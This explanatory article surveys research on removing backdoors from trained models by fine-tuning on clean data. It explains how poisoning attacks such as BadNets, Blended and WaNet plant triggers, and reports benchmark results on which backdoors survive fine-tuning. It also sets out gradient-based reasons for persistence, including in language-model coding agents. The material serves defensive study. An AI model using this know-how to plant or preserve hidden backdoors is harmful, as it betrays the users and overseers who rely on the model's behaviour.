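# Removing backdoors from trained models by fine-tuning on clean data

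## Backdoors and the idea of removing them by retraining on clean data

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned link between a trigger and a behaviour an attacker has chosen. The trigger is a pattern in the input, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph, a faint picture laid over the whole image, or a phrase in a language model's prompt. When the trigger is present, the model produces the attacker's target output, which for an image classifier is usually one fixed label. Otherwise the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing finds nothing wrong. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a road-sign detector that misclassified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a sticker the size of a Post-it note. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs stayed within three percentage points of that of a detector without the backdoor.

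Purification means changing a backdoored model so that the backdoor stops working but the model stays accurate on ordinary inputs. The simplest method, plain fine-tuning, is to continue training the model in the usual way on data that the owner trusts to be free of triggers. Its main appeal is that it requires no knowledge of the attack. Since 2017, researchers have reported both successes and failures with it.

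### How poisoned examples teach a trigger

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as birds, frogs and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker picks 5,000 training images that do not show birds, paints a white 3 by 3 pixel square in the lower right corner of each, and changes their labels to "bird". *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives such a square as the typical BadNets trigger. The victim, unaware of the changes, then trains a classifier on all 50,000 images.

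Training adjusts the model's weights θ to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions lie from the labels. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, split that loss into a clean and a poisoned part. For a single target label t it reads:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{\text{clean}} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j), t)$$

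The clean sum goes down when the model recognises birds by their shape and plumage. This doesn't lower the poisoned sum, because the mislabelled trucks and frogs share no features with birds, and the only feature they share with one another is the white square. The easiest way to lower both sums is to keep the ordinary features and add a detector for the square that overrides them. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) make the same point in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, arguing that once the labels are false, only the pattern can account for them. Gu and colleagues located the detector in two models. In a digit classifier, they found first-layer filters that had specialised in the trigger. In the road-sign model, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

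Three quantities describe the result. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's label, here 5,000 out of 50,000, or 10%. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

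$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f_\theta(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right]$$

where T adds the trigger. The condition y ≠ t leaves out real birds, which the model would call birds anyway. On CIFAR-10 the test therefore uses the 9,000 images of the other nine classes.

A successful attack scores high on both clean accuracy and ASR. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) poisoned CIFAR-10 at a rate of 10%, using a subtler trigger than a white square, and reached a clean accuracy of 94.15% and an ASR of 99.55%. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, got 93.65% from the same type of network trained without poison. Clean accuracy therefore doesn't reveal the backdoor. The 10% rate is a laboratory convention, and an attacker can succeed with far less. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reached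 an ASR above 90% in a face-recognition system with about 50 poisoned images in a training set of roughly 600,000.

Two further measures matter once somebody tries to repair the model. Robust accuracy is the share of triggered images that get their true label back. It can stay low even when ASR falls, since a repaired model may stop calling the patched truck a bird and call it a frog instead. The defence effectiveness rate (DER) weighs the fall in ASR against the fall in clean accuracy:

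$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{clean accuracy}}) + 1}{2}$$

Each Δ is the value before the defence minus the value after it. A defence that cuts ASR from 99% to 5% and lowers accuracy by two points scores 0.96. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, so a middling DER can look better than it is.

### The attacks and the datasets

Attacks differ first in whether they tamper with labels. In the terms of *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), a dirty-label attack puts the trigger on images from other classes and changes their labels to the target, as in the CIFAR-10 example. A clean-label attack puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, and leaves the labels as they were. Eight attacks recur in the literature on purification, the first six of them dirty-label:

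- BadNets pastes the same visible patch in the same place on every poisoned image.
- Blended, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image, so that the result is (1 − λ) parts original and λ parts trigger.
- SSBA, from Li and colleagues, hides a short text string in each image as invisible noise by means of an encoder network, so that the noise differs from image to image.
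- WaNet bends the image slightly along a fixed, smooth warping field and adds no foreign content.
- Input-aware, from *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), uses a generator network to make a different trigger for each image, with a penalty that stops the generator from settling on a single pattern.
- LF (low-frequency) uses a smooth trigger, which Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, designed after finding that many earlier triggers left conspicuous high-frequency traces.
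- SIG, from Barni and colleagues, adds faint sinusoidal stripes to images of the target class.
- Label-consistent, from Turner and colleagues, first distorts target-class images a little to make them hard to recognise, then adds a corner patch.

The WaNet and Input-aware attacks require control of both the training process and the data. Wu and colleagues classify the other six attacks as pure data poisoning, which an attacker can carry out by secretly adding images to a dataset.

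Clean-label attacks exist because false labels are easy to spot. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned, by how badly each label fitted. Among the 300 worst fits they found about 20 of the poisoned images, plainly mislabelled. But when the labels are correct, the model can recognise a patched bird as a bird without learning the trigger. When the same researchers restricted the BadNets attack to correctly labelled images, it failed. Even with 25% of the target class poisoned, ASR passed 50% for only one class. Their distortions make the bird itself hard to learn from, so that the model learns the trigger instead. Barni and colleagues instead poisoned a larger share of the target class. On handwritten digits their attack weakened quickly once fewer than 20% of the target class carried the signal,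 whereas they estimated that dirty-label attacks need 1–4% of samples. Poisoning rates can be given as a share of the target class or of the whole training set. Each CIFAR-10 class holds a tenth of the training images, so a clean-label attack that poisoned 10% of the whole set would have to mark every bird.

Most of the experiments on image classifiers use one of three datasets. Wu and colleagues obtained the accuracies below without poisoning.

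| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training / test images | Image size (pixels) | Clean accuracy, PreAct-ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | everyday objects and animals | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 32 × 32 | 93.65% |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 39,209 / 12,630 | 32 × 32 | 98.11% |
| Tiny ImageNet | a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection | 200 | 100,000 / 10,000 | 64 × 64 | 57.81% |

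ResNet-18 is an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections that carry a signal past some of the layers, and PreAct-ResNet18 is a close variant. In both, the layers before the last one form the feature extractor, which turns an image into a vector of numbers. The last linear layer, the classifier head, turns that vector into a label. Both the models and the images are small by today's standards. Wu and colleagues found that most defences did markedly worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the smaller datasets, so a method that has succeeded only on CIFAR-10 has been shown to work only on an easy dataset.

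### What the defender has to work with

In the usual scenario, a user sends data to a training service or downloads a trained model from a public repository, then checks the model's accuracy on held-out examples that the attacker has never seen. The backdoored model passes this check. The user can change any of the model's weights and has a small set of trusted, correctly labelled clean data. In the BackdoorBench comparisons, this set is 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. How a real defender would obtain such data is a separate problem. The user doesn't know the trigger or the target, or even whether a backdoor exists, and often can't access the original training data.

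A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure ASR. The ASR figures in the literature come from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves and therefore know its trigger. If a defender fine-tunes a suspect model and clean accuracy holds steady, they still can't tell whether the backdoor is gone.

Training a new model from scratch would avoid the problem, but the user went to a third party to avoid doing that. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reports fine-tuning AlexNet, an older image network, in under an hour, and cites a figure of more than six days for training it from scratch.

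### Why retraining looked promising

A neural network that learns one task and then trains only on another tends to lose the first, because the new training overwrites weights that the old skill depended on. Engineers normally regard this as a nuisance, but it seemed to offer a way to remove backdoors. If a defender trains the network on examples without the trigger, the response to the trigger should fade because training no longer reinforces it.

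Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, were the first to try retraining on clean data, with the stated aim of making the network "forget" the backdoor. They trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and to give any 4 in a printed computer font a label chosen by the attacker. The networks gave printed 4s that label 99.2% of the time. The researchers then continued training on handwritten digits alone. After 12,000 digits, the rate had fallen to 5.9%, and clean accuracy had fallen by about two points. A network without a backdoor lost the same two points under the same treatment, so the drop in accuracy probably came from retraining on a narrow sample and had little to do with the backdoor.

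The result was encouraging, but the test was easy. The 12,000 digits were a fifth of the original training set, four times the share that later benchmarks allow, and the rate fell below 10% only after retraining on 10,000 of them. The trigger was also a separate kind of picture, not a patch that works on any image.

Two months earlier, Gu and colleagues had published a less encouraging result. They took a backdoored classifier of American road signs and retrained it on clean Swedish ones. The new model scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, a gap of 13 points, compared with 2.5 points for a model retrained from a clean original. The backdoor was weaker after retraining but still worked. However, they retrained only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. The neurons that responded to the trigger were in the convolutional layers, which were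 kept fixed, so the retraining could not have changed them.

*Fine-Pruning* tested the idea more fairly in May 2018 and found that fine-tuning alone is not enough. It reproduced three published attacks, then fine-tuned each model on clean data until training converged. Attack success fell from 100% to 0% in a face-recognition network, where the trigger was a pair of sunglasses, but only from 77% to 43.5% in a speech recogniser. In a traffic-sign detector it fell from 99.1% to 92.1%, although that attack counted any wrong answer as a success, which is easier to achieve than a specific one.

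The same work offers an explanation for why a network may not forget its backdoor. Neurons that serve the backdoor are inactive on clean inputs, so changing them would not reduce the error on clean data. Gradient descent, the procedure that updates the weights, also changes only the weights of neurons that at least one training example activates, so fine-tuning on clean data leaves the backdoor neurons as they are. This explanation fits the traffic-sign results well but the face results badly, because the face network had clearly visible backdoor neurons of this kind and plain fine-tuning still disabled the attack completely.

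The proposed remedy was to delete the neurons that are least active on clean images, then fine-tune the network. This reduced the attack success rate to 0%, 2% and 28.8% in the three cases. Deletion alone is not enough, because an attacker who expects it can train the backdoor into the same neurons that handle ordinary inputs. Much of the later work on purification tries to make fine-tuning strong enough to remove backdoors by itself.

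### Three situations in which a model is reused

How well fine-tuning is likely to remove a backdoor depends partly on what the user wants the model for. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three situations, and plain fine-tuning works best in the first and worst in the last.

A user may start from a pretrained encoder, a feature extractor that someone else has trained on a large set of images, usually without labels. The user then adds a classifier head for their own task. Without labels to falsify, an attacker targets the features instead. BadEncoder, the standard example, trains the encoder to give every triggered image nearly the same feature vector as one chosen target image. Any head trained on these features will then tend to assign triggered images to the target image's class. Attacks of this type generally assume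 that the user trains only the head, but many users also train the encoder, which changes the weights that contain the backdoor.

In the transfer setting, the user takes a complete classifier, such as a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, replaces its head and fine-tunes the result for a new set of classes. The attacker's original target label disappears with the old head. The attacker can still hope that triggered images will keep clustering together and all land in one of the new classes, though nobody can predict which one. The Swedish road signs were an example of the transfer setting, with part of the network frozen.

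The third possibility is that the user deploys the classifier as received, with the same classes and the same head. Sha and colleagues call this the standalone situation and regard it as the most common and the most difficult. In the first two situations, the user has to fine-tune anyway and already has clean data, so any purification requires no extra step. Here, fine-tuning is an extra step that serves only to remove a possible backdoor, and the model already performs well on every clean example the user can test. Sha and colleagues assume that the standalone user can obtain a clean version of the original training set. BackdoorBench provides only 5%, so their success rates for this situation are not directly comparable with results obtained from that smaller amount of data.

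## Running plain fine-tuning and what it achieves

A user with a suspect CIFAR-10 classifier and 2,500 trusted images can run plain fine-tuning in a few minutes and will usually lose little accuracy. Published results vary on how often this removes the backdoor, partly because some backdoors are harder to remove than others and partly because researchers call quite different training runs "fine-tuning".

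### The procedure

The user first sets aside part of the clean data, say 500 of the 2,500 images, to check that the model still works, and trains on the rest. An accuracy of 92% measured on 500 images has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the user can't tell a one-point drop from chance. Setting aside more images would make the estimate more precise but leave fewer for training.

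The next choice is which layers to train. Plain fine-tuning normally trains every layer. Linear probing trains only the classifier head, which is fast but leaves the feature extractor as the attacker built it. With very large models, users often train only an adapter, a small module of extra weights attached to a fixed network.

Training then lowers the cross-entropy loss on the n clean training images:

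$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, so the loss is zero when p is 1 for every image. This is the attacker's original training objective without the term for poisoned data. It doesn't include the trigger, so it doesn't penalise a model for still responding to it.

The computer shuffles the images into small batches and, for each batch B, moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

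$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L_B(\theta)$$

The learning rate η sets the length of the step, and an epoch is one pass through all the images. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) report the fullest baseline figures of this kind in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. On CIFAR-10, they used a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 256 images and 100 epochs. They added momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly. With 2,500 images, each epoch has ten batches, so the whole run makes about 1,000 updates, compared with nearly 20,000 for the full 50,000 images. Sha and colleagues needed 0.617 GPU-hours for 100 epochs on all of CIFAR-10, so a run on 5% of it would take roughly two minutes.

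After each epoch, the user measures accuracy on the validation images and either keeps the best version or stops when accuracy falls too far. Researchers more often run a fixed number of epochs. Either way, the backdoor can survive unnoticed. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model carrying the Blended attack, accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 92.5%, but the trigger still worked on 82% of images.

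Data augmentation, which randomly alters the clean images during training, is optional. The added variety is meant to push the weights further from where the attacker left them. Guo and colleagues describe three versions: adding random noise to each image, redrawing images in the style of another picture, and applying six transformations that one group chose from 71 candidates. For the noise method, they list an ASR of 0–20% after treatment, at about 90% accuracy, on faces, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. However, that method also reconstructs the trigger, using images on which the models before and after fine-tuning disagree, and then trains against it, so the result can't be attributed to noise alone. The method was also tested only on visible triggers. Augmentation takes little extra work, but the evidence that it removes backdoors by itself is weak.

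### Results attack by attack

Zhu and colleagues took PreAct-ResNet18 models backdoored by ten different attacks, all with a 10% poisoning rate, and fine-tuned them on 5% clean data. Mean ASR fell from 95.7% to 38.8%. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2025) repeated the baseline for seven attacks with the same type of network, poisoning rate and share of clean data, using poisoned models from the BackdoorBench website where available.

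| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ASR before → after, Zhu and colleagues | ASR before → after, Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.8% → 1.7% | 95.0% → 1.5% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 74.4% → 1.2% | not included |
| WaNet | 98.9% → 1.3% | 89.7% → 17.1% |
| SIG | 97.9% → 5.7% | 98.3% → 2.4% |
| CLA (a clean-label attack) | 99.9% → 10.8% | not included |
| Trojan | 100.0% → 35.5% | not included |
| Input-aware | 98.4% → 65.9% | 98.3% → 1.7% |
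| Blended | 97.7% → 82.2% | 99.9% → 96.1% |
| SSBA | 97.1% → 90.0% | 97.9% → 74.8% |
| LF | 99.1% → 93.9% | 99.3% → 78.4% |
| Mean | 95.7% → 38.8% | 96.9% → 38.9% |

In the all-to-all version of BadNets, the trigger makes the model label each class as the next one instead of giving every input the same label. Trojan uses a trigger computed to activate particular neurons.

Hardly any of these attacks end near the mean. In the 2023 results, five of the ten end below 11% and four stay above 65%, with only Trojan near the middle. Blended, SSBA and LF survive in both sets of results. All three spread a faint pattern over the whole image. SIG and WaNet also alter the whole image, but fine-tuning mostly removes them, so the size of the trigger does not by itself explain which attacks survive.

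The two means agree almost exactly only by coincidence, since they cover different sets of attacks. On the seven attacks that both groups tested, the 2023 mean is 48.7%. The results for Input-aware are hard to reconcile because one group would report that fine-tuning fails against it and the other that it succeeds.

In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) give stronger evidence that plain fine-tuning removes some backdoors but not others, because they repeated the whole experiment with different random seeds. They counted a backdoor as cleared when the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 5% or less. Plain fine-tuning cleared BadNets in all eleven models they trained with BackdoorBench's recipe. They also tested 23 models backdoored with Blended, LF, FTrojanNN or Refool. On each model they tried plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation (NAD), in which a fine-tuned copy of the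 model guides the training of the original. Only one of these 69 attempts cleared the backdoor.

The results also depend on the dataset and the network. On Tiny ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues found that mean ASR over eight attacks fell from 89.6% to 41.8%, much as it had on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB it fell only from 97.7% to 62.4%, and even BadNets still succeeded 45.8% of the time. They trained on GTSRB for 50 epochs instead of 100, with slightly fewer images, which may explain part of the difference. Fine-tuning worked better on VGG19-BN, an older convolutional design without shortcut connections. Its mean ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.4% to 16.4%, although Blended still worked on 56% of images and SSBA on 62%.

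Any loss of clean accuracy is small. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhu and colleagues, mean clean accuracy rose from 91.2% to 91.8%. The rise comes from the SIG and CLA attacks, whose models started near 84.5% and finished above 90%. These attacks poisoned every image in the target class, so the models had probably never learned to recognise ordinary images of that class, and fine-tuning supplied the missing examples. Over the other eight attacks, accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average.

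Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models trained with BackdoorBench's BadNets recipe but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor. Accuracy fell by 0.13 points. A user who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor can therefore fine-tune it as a precaution with little loss of accuracy.

### Results by how the model is reused

Sha and colleagues report success rates that follow their order of difficulty for the three situations. All their models except the encoder come from attacks with a poisoning rate of 10%.

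Their encoder was backdoored with BadEncoder. They had pretrained it on CIFAR-10 and adapted it to STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. When they trained only a new classifier head, ASR was 0.998. When they trained the whole model, ASR fell to 0.127 within one epoch, close to the one in ten expected from a model unaffected by the trigger. But BadEncoder is a fragile attack. With an encoder pretrained on STL-10 and adapted to CIFAR-10, ASR was only 0.002 after training the head alone.

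Other encoder backdoors survive fine-tuning better. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024) reports on attacks that poison the unlabelled images an encoder learns from. After 30 epochs of training the whole model on labelled CIFAR-10 images, one attack still had an ASR of 83%, and another 70%. On ImageNet-100, a larger dataset with 100 classes, the ASR was 25% after 15 epochs. Training the whole encoder therefore defeats the best-known encoder backdoor but does not reliably remove others.

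To test the transfer setting, Sha and colleagues planted a BadNets backdoor in a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, then replaced the head and fine-tuned the model on CIFAR-10. ASR here means the largest share of triggered images assigned to any one CIFAR-10 class. It fell from 0.945 to 0.378 after one epoch and to about 0.2 after 20, then stayed near that level and was 0.221 after 100. With ten classes, ASR would be roughly 0.1 if the trigger had no effect, so fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor but not all of it.

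Plain fine-tuning worked worst on the model used as received. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with the Blended attack, 100 epochs of fine-tuning on the entire clean training set reduced the ASR only from 0.997 to 0.978. In this situation, the claim in the title *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* depends on a modified method with a much higher learning rate.

Newer speech experiments show a similar divide between models. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) tests backdoors triggered by one particular speaker's voice. In Whisper-medium, a speech-recognition model, clean fine-tuning on VoxPopuli, a set of unrelated recordings, cut the attack's success rate to at most 2.3%. Fine-tuning on VoxCeleb, another speech collection, cut it to 0%, whether or not the data included the target speaker. In Qwen2.5-3B, a multimodal model, fine-tuning on VoxPopuli lowered the average success rate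 only from 46.5% to 32.5%. The Whisper backdoor therefore mainly endangers people who use the model unchanged, while the multimodal backdoor may well survive a user's own fine-tuning.

### Why published baselines disagree

Most papers that propose a new purification method include plain fine-tuning as a baseline, usually called "vanilla" or "conventional" fine-tuning. Its settings vary widely between papers. The table includes two baselines for models that handle both images and text. *InverTune* (2025) fine-tunes a model that learns to match images with captions, using a matching loss instead of cross-entropy. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) fine-tunes only the adapter of a model that answers questions about images or describes them.

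| Baseline | Model and poisoning rate | Clean data | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10, 10% | 5% of the training set | 0.01 | 100 |
| Wei and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10, 10% | 5% of the training set | 0.01 (BackdoorBench default) | 100 |
| Xu and colleagues, own models | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 5% | 5% of the training set | 0.01 | 100 |
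| Sha and colleagues, model used as received | PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10, 10% | the whole training set | 0.001 | 100 |
| Sha and colleagues, encoder | ResNet-18 encoder with BadEncoder | labelled data for the new task | 0.0003 | up to 200 |
| *InverTune* | image–caption matching model | 500,000 image–caption pairs | 0.0000045 | 10 |
| *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models* | adapter of a vision-language model | 1,000 examples | 0.0002 | 2 |

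The learning rates cannot all be compared directly, because some of these runs use Adam or AdamW, which rescale each step. The same learning rate therefore changes the weights differently than it would under the basic update rule.

The learning rate can matter more than the amount of clean data when the procedure is otherwise similar. Sha and colleagues used twenty times as much clean data as Zhu and colleagues but a tenth of the learning rate, and the Blended attack's ASR after fine-tuning was 98%, compared with 82% for Zhu and colleagues. The poisoned models also came from different training runs, so this comparison is only suggestive.

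The effect of the clean-data share is harder to judge from single runs. When Zhu and colleagues doubled the share from 5% to 10%, the ASR after fine-tuning fell from 65.9% to 10.4% for Input-aware but rose from 35.5% to 99.6% for Trojan. More clean data is unlikely to have strengthened the Trojan backdoor, so results for some attacks probably vary widely between runs.

Poisoning rates differ as well. Wu and colleagues illustrate their main benchmark results with a 5% poisoning rate, while both sets of results in the attack-by-attack table use 10%. Some attacks are weaker at lower rates even before any defence, so fine-tuning may have contributed little to a low final ASR.

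Even with all these settings equal, the result can depend on how the attacker trained the model. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two groups of models backdoored with the same 3 by 3 pixel BadNets patch, using a learning rate of 0.01, 100 epochs and 5% clean data for both. Mean ASR fell to 1.5% in the eleven models trained with BackdoorBench's recipe (100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01), but only to 36.9% in the eight trained with the team's own recipe (40 epochs at 0.1). Fine-tuning cleared the backdoor from just one of those eight.

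To find the cause, the researchers trained three new models in their own code with BackdoorBench's learning rate and number of epochs. Fine-tuning these models reduced ASR to 2.0%. When they changed the learning rate but kept the 40 epochs, fine-tuning reduced ASR only to 13.2%. The training recipe clearly matters, but with three models per condition, they could not attribute the difference to any single part of it.

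They also found a flaw in the benchmark that affects WaNet and Input-aware. Training normally lowers the learning rate towards the end so that the model settles. BackdoorBench's configuration for these two attacks and a third, BPP, schedules the first reduction too late, when training has already finished. The resulting models are undertrained, and fine-tuning completes their training. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of nearly clean models from the WaNet recipe by about two points. A reported gain in accuracy on these attacks may therefore be due to the undertrained original model rather than the defence.

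The learning-rate schedule used to train the backdoored model also affects how often the backdoor is removed. Xu and colleagues applied fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD to eleven BadNets models trained with the normal schedule, and all 33 attempts removed the backdoor. When they trained the models without the final reduction in learning rate, only 15 of 33 attempts did.

Some poisoned models have only a weak backdoor to remove. In three of eleven runs of the WaNet attack, ASR before any defence was only 37–75%, although clean accuracy was normal. At that rate, a researcher who trains a single WaNet model has a more than one in four chance of testing a defence on a backdoor that the model did not fully learn.

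Results for other baseline methods vary just as much between papers. Zhu and colleagues report that fine-pruning reduced the Blended attack's success rate to 8.3%, while Wei and colleagues, nominally using the same benchmark's settings, found a rate of 99.3% after fine-pruning. A new method can look much better or worse depending on which figure it is compared with, so a comparison is informative only when the same researchers have run both methods on the same poisoned models.

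Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found such problems throughout the field. They reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments, in which how well a defence worked varied substantially with the setup. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about a fifth on the full ImageNet. Researchers rarely tested defences against clean-label attacks or against attackers who knew which defence to expect.

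## Why plain fine-tuning often leaves the trigger working

About 1,000 updates on clean images usually disable a BadNets backdoor, but Blended, SSBA and LF backdoors survive the same treatment. *Fine-Pruning* attributed such failures to neurons that clean images never activate, so fine-tuning never changes them. Later researchers measured the weights, gradients, losses and features of backdoored models. Their explanations overlap, and none accounts for every result.

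### A clean loss with little left to reduce

Fine-tuning moves the weights only as far as the gradients of the clean loss take them. A backdoored model has usually seen the defender's images, or very similar ones, in its original training and already classifies them well. With cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct label's score is proportional to the probability the model still gives to other labels, so an image classified correctly with 99% confidence produces a tenth of the gradient on that score that one at 90% does. Zhu and colleagues suspected that such small gradients cannot move a model away from the weights the attacker left.

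In one run, 100 epochs of fine-tuning cut the Blended attack's success rate only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The last convolutional layer has 512 neurons, and fine-tuning hardly changed the norm (the length of the weight vector) of most of them. A neuron's involvement in the backdoor was measured by how much its activation differs between a clean image and the same image with the trigger. On the first batch of 256 clean images, the gradients were very small for all 512 neurons and no larger for those most involved in the backdoor. Fine-tuning changed the whole layer only slightly, and it changed the backdoor neurons no more than the others.

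This result also counts against the explanation in *Fine-Pruning*, at least for this model. If the backdoor neurons were inactive on clean images, their gradients should have been smaller than those of other neurons. The gradients were about the same size, which suggests that the backdoor neurons also help to classify clean images.

Across ten attacks, the neurons most involved in the backdoor tended to have the largest norms. Zhu and colleagues reason that large weights allow the trigger's features to override ordinary ones. In a simple experiment that supports this, they added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss, equal to a constant γ times the squared size of all weights. With γ = 0.005, fine-tuning cut the Blended attack's success rate to 7.7% with accuracy at 91.8%, but the LF attack still succeeded 33.1% of the time. With γ = 0.05, accuracy on the Blended model fell to 28%. Shrinking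 every weight is a crude remedy, and the group went on to use sharpness-aware minimization, which changes the large weights most.

If a low clean loss protects a backdoor, a model that classifies clean images poorly should lose its backdoor more easily. The two clean-label attacks in the same experiments, SIG and CLA, allow a rough test. At a 10% poisoning rate, they poison every training image in the target class, which lowers clean accuracy. At 5%, they poison only half of the class, and accuracy is normal.

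| Attack | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy before fine-tuning | ASR before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 10% | 84.5% | 97.9% → 5.7% |
| SIG | 5% | 93.3% | 95.1% → 92.4% |
| CLA | 10% | 84.6% | 99.9% → 10.8% |
| CLA | 5% | 93.5% | 99.3% → 96.3% |

Only the models with something left to learn lost their backdoors. The poisoning rate also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but a different kind of experiment points to the same explanation. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) repeatedly updated small image networks on clean data that drifted slightly each time, for example in hue. The further the data drifted between updates, the sooner the networks lost their backdoors. Unfamiliar data raises the clean loss, so fine-tuning has to change the weights more to bring it back down.

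A low clean loss explains why the weights move so little, but not why a small move removes one backdoor and leaves another working. The BadNets model of Zhu and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 91.8%, slightly below that of the Blended model, and fine-tuning still removed its backdoor.

### How one clean update affects the backdoor

The effect of a small move depends on its direction. Define the backdoor loss as the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the attacker's target when it sees the trigger. A low backdoor loss means a working backdoor, so a defender wants this loss to rise. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, work out how a single clean update changes it. The update moves the weights from θ to θ − η g_clean, where g_clean is the gradient of the clean loss. For a short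 step, the backdoor loss changes by its own gradient, g_bd, multiplied by that displacement:

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta \; g_{\text{bd}}^{\top} g_{\text{clean}}$$

The product of the two gradients is an inner product, the sum of their weight-by-weight products. The clean update weakens the backdoor if the inner product is negative, strengthens it if positive, and leaves it nearly unchanged if close to zero.

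The process can be slow. Suppose, for illustration, that the inner product is −0.001 and the learning rate is 0.01. Each update then raises the backdoor loss by 0.00001. To bring the target's probability down from nearly 1 to 0.1, which is chance level with ten classes, the loss has to rise by log 10, or about 2.3, which takes 230,000 updates. The usual run has about 1,000, after which the target's probability would still be 99%. Momentum of 0.9 makes each step up to ten times as effective, but at least 23,000 updates would still be needed. To finish within 1,000 without momentum, the inner product would have to be −0.23.

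The inner product is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it is close to zero if any of these three factors is. The measurements by Zhu and colleagues concern the length of the clean gradient.

A thoroughly trained backdoor has a small gradient because the gradient from a triggered image, like that from a clean one, shrinks as the model becomes more certain of the target. When the model assigns the target a probability of 99.99%, the gradient is roughly a tenth as large as at 99.9%, so the backdoor starts out stronger and erodes more slowly. As the backdoor weakens, its gradient grows and the erosion speeds up. The estimate of 230,000 updates is therefore too high if the clean gradient stays the same. This acceleration may also help explain why so few attacks end up half removed, although nobody has tested that directly.

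The angle between the backdoor's gradient and the ordinary task's gradient depends on how much the two tasks use the same weights. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that identified orthogonality, a right angle between these gradients, as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks. The inner product of orthogonal gradients is zero, however long they are. The dormant neurons in *Fine-Pruning* are an extreme case, because the ordinary task's gradient is exactly zero on the weights that feed into them.

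However, orthogonality doesn't protect a backdoor from every defence. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes research that treated a backdoor as a second learned task and found existing defences weakest against attacks with low orthogonality. For plain fine-tuning, the sign of the inner product would then matter, because overlapping tasks can conflict or support each other.

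Zhan and colleagues tested the formula's predictions on coding agents, language models that edit and run software. They measured gradient compatibility, their term for the inner product divided by the length of the backdoor gradient. It was negative in three ordinary backdoored models, between −0.079 and −0.135. As the formula predicts, clean training weakened these backdoors, and ASR fell from 100% to between 7% and 20% after 3,000 updates.

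They then built variants of one backdoored model with compatibility close to zero but different starting strengths. After the same clean training, the weakest had an ASR of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, ASR after training generally rose with compatibility, though not with every increase. The researchers could hold the second factor only roughly constant in each comparison. They stress that the formula describes a single small step, and that the gradients can change direction over thousands of steps.

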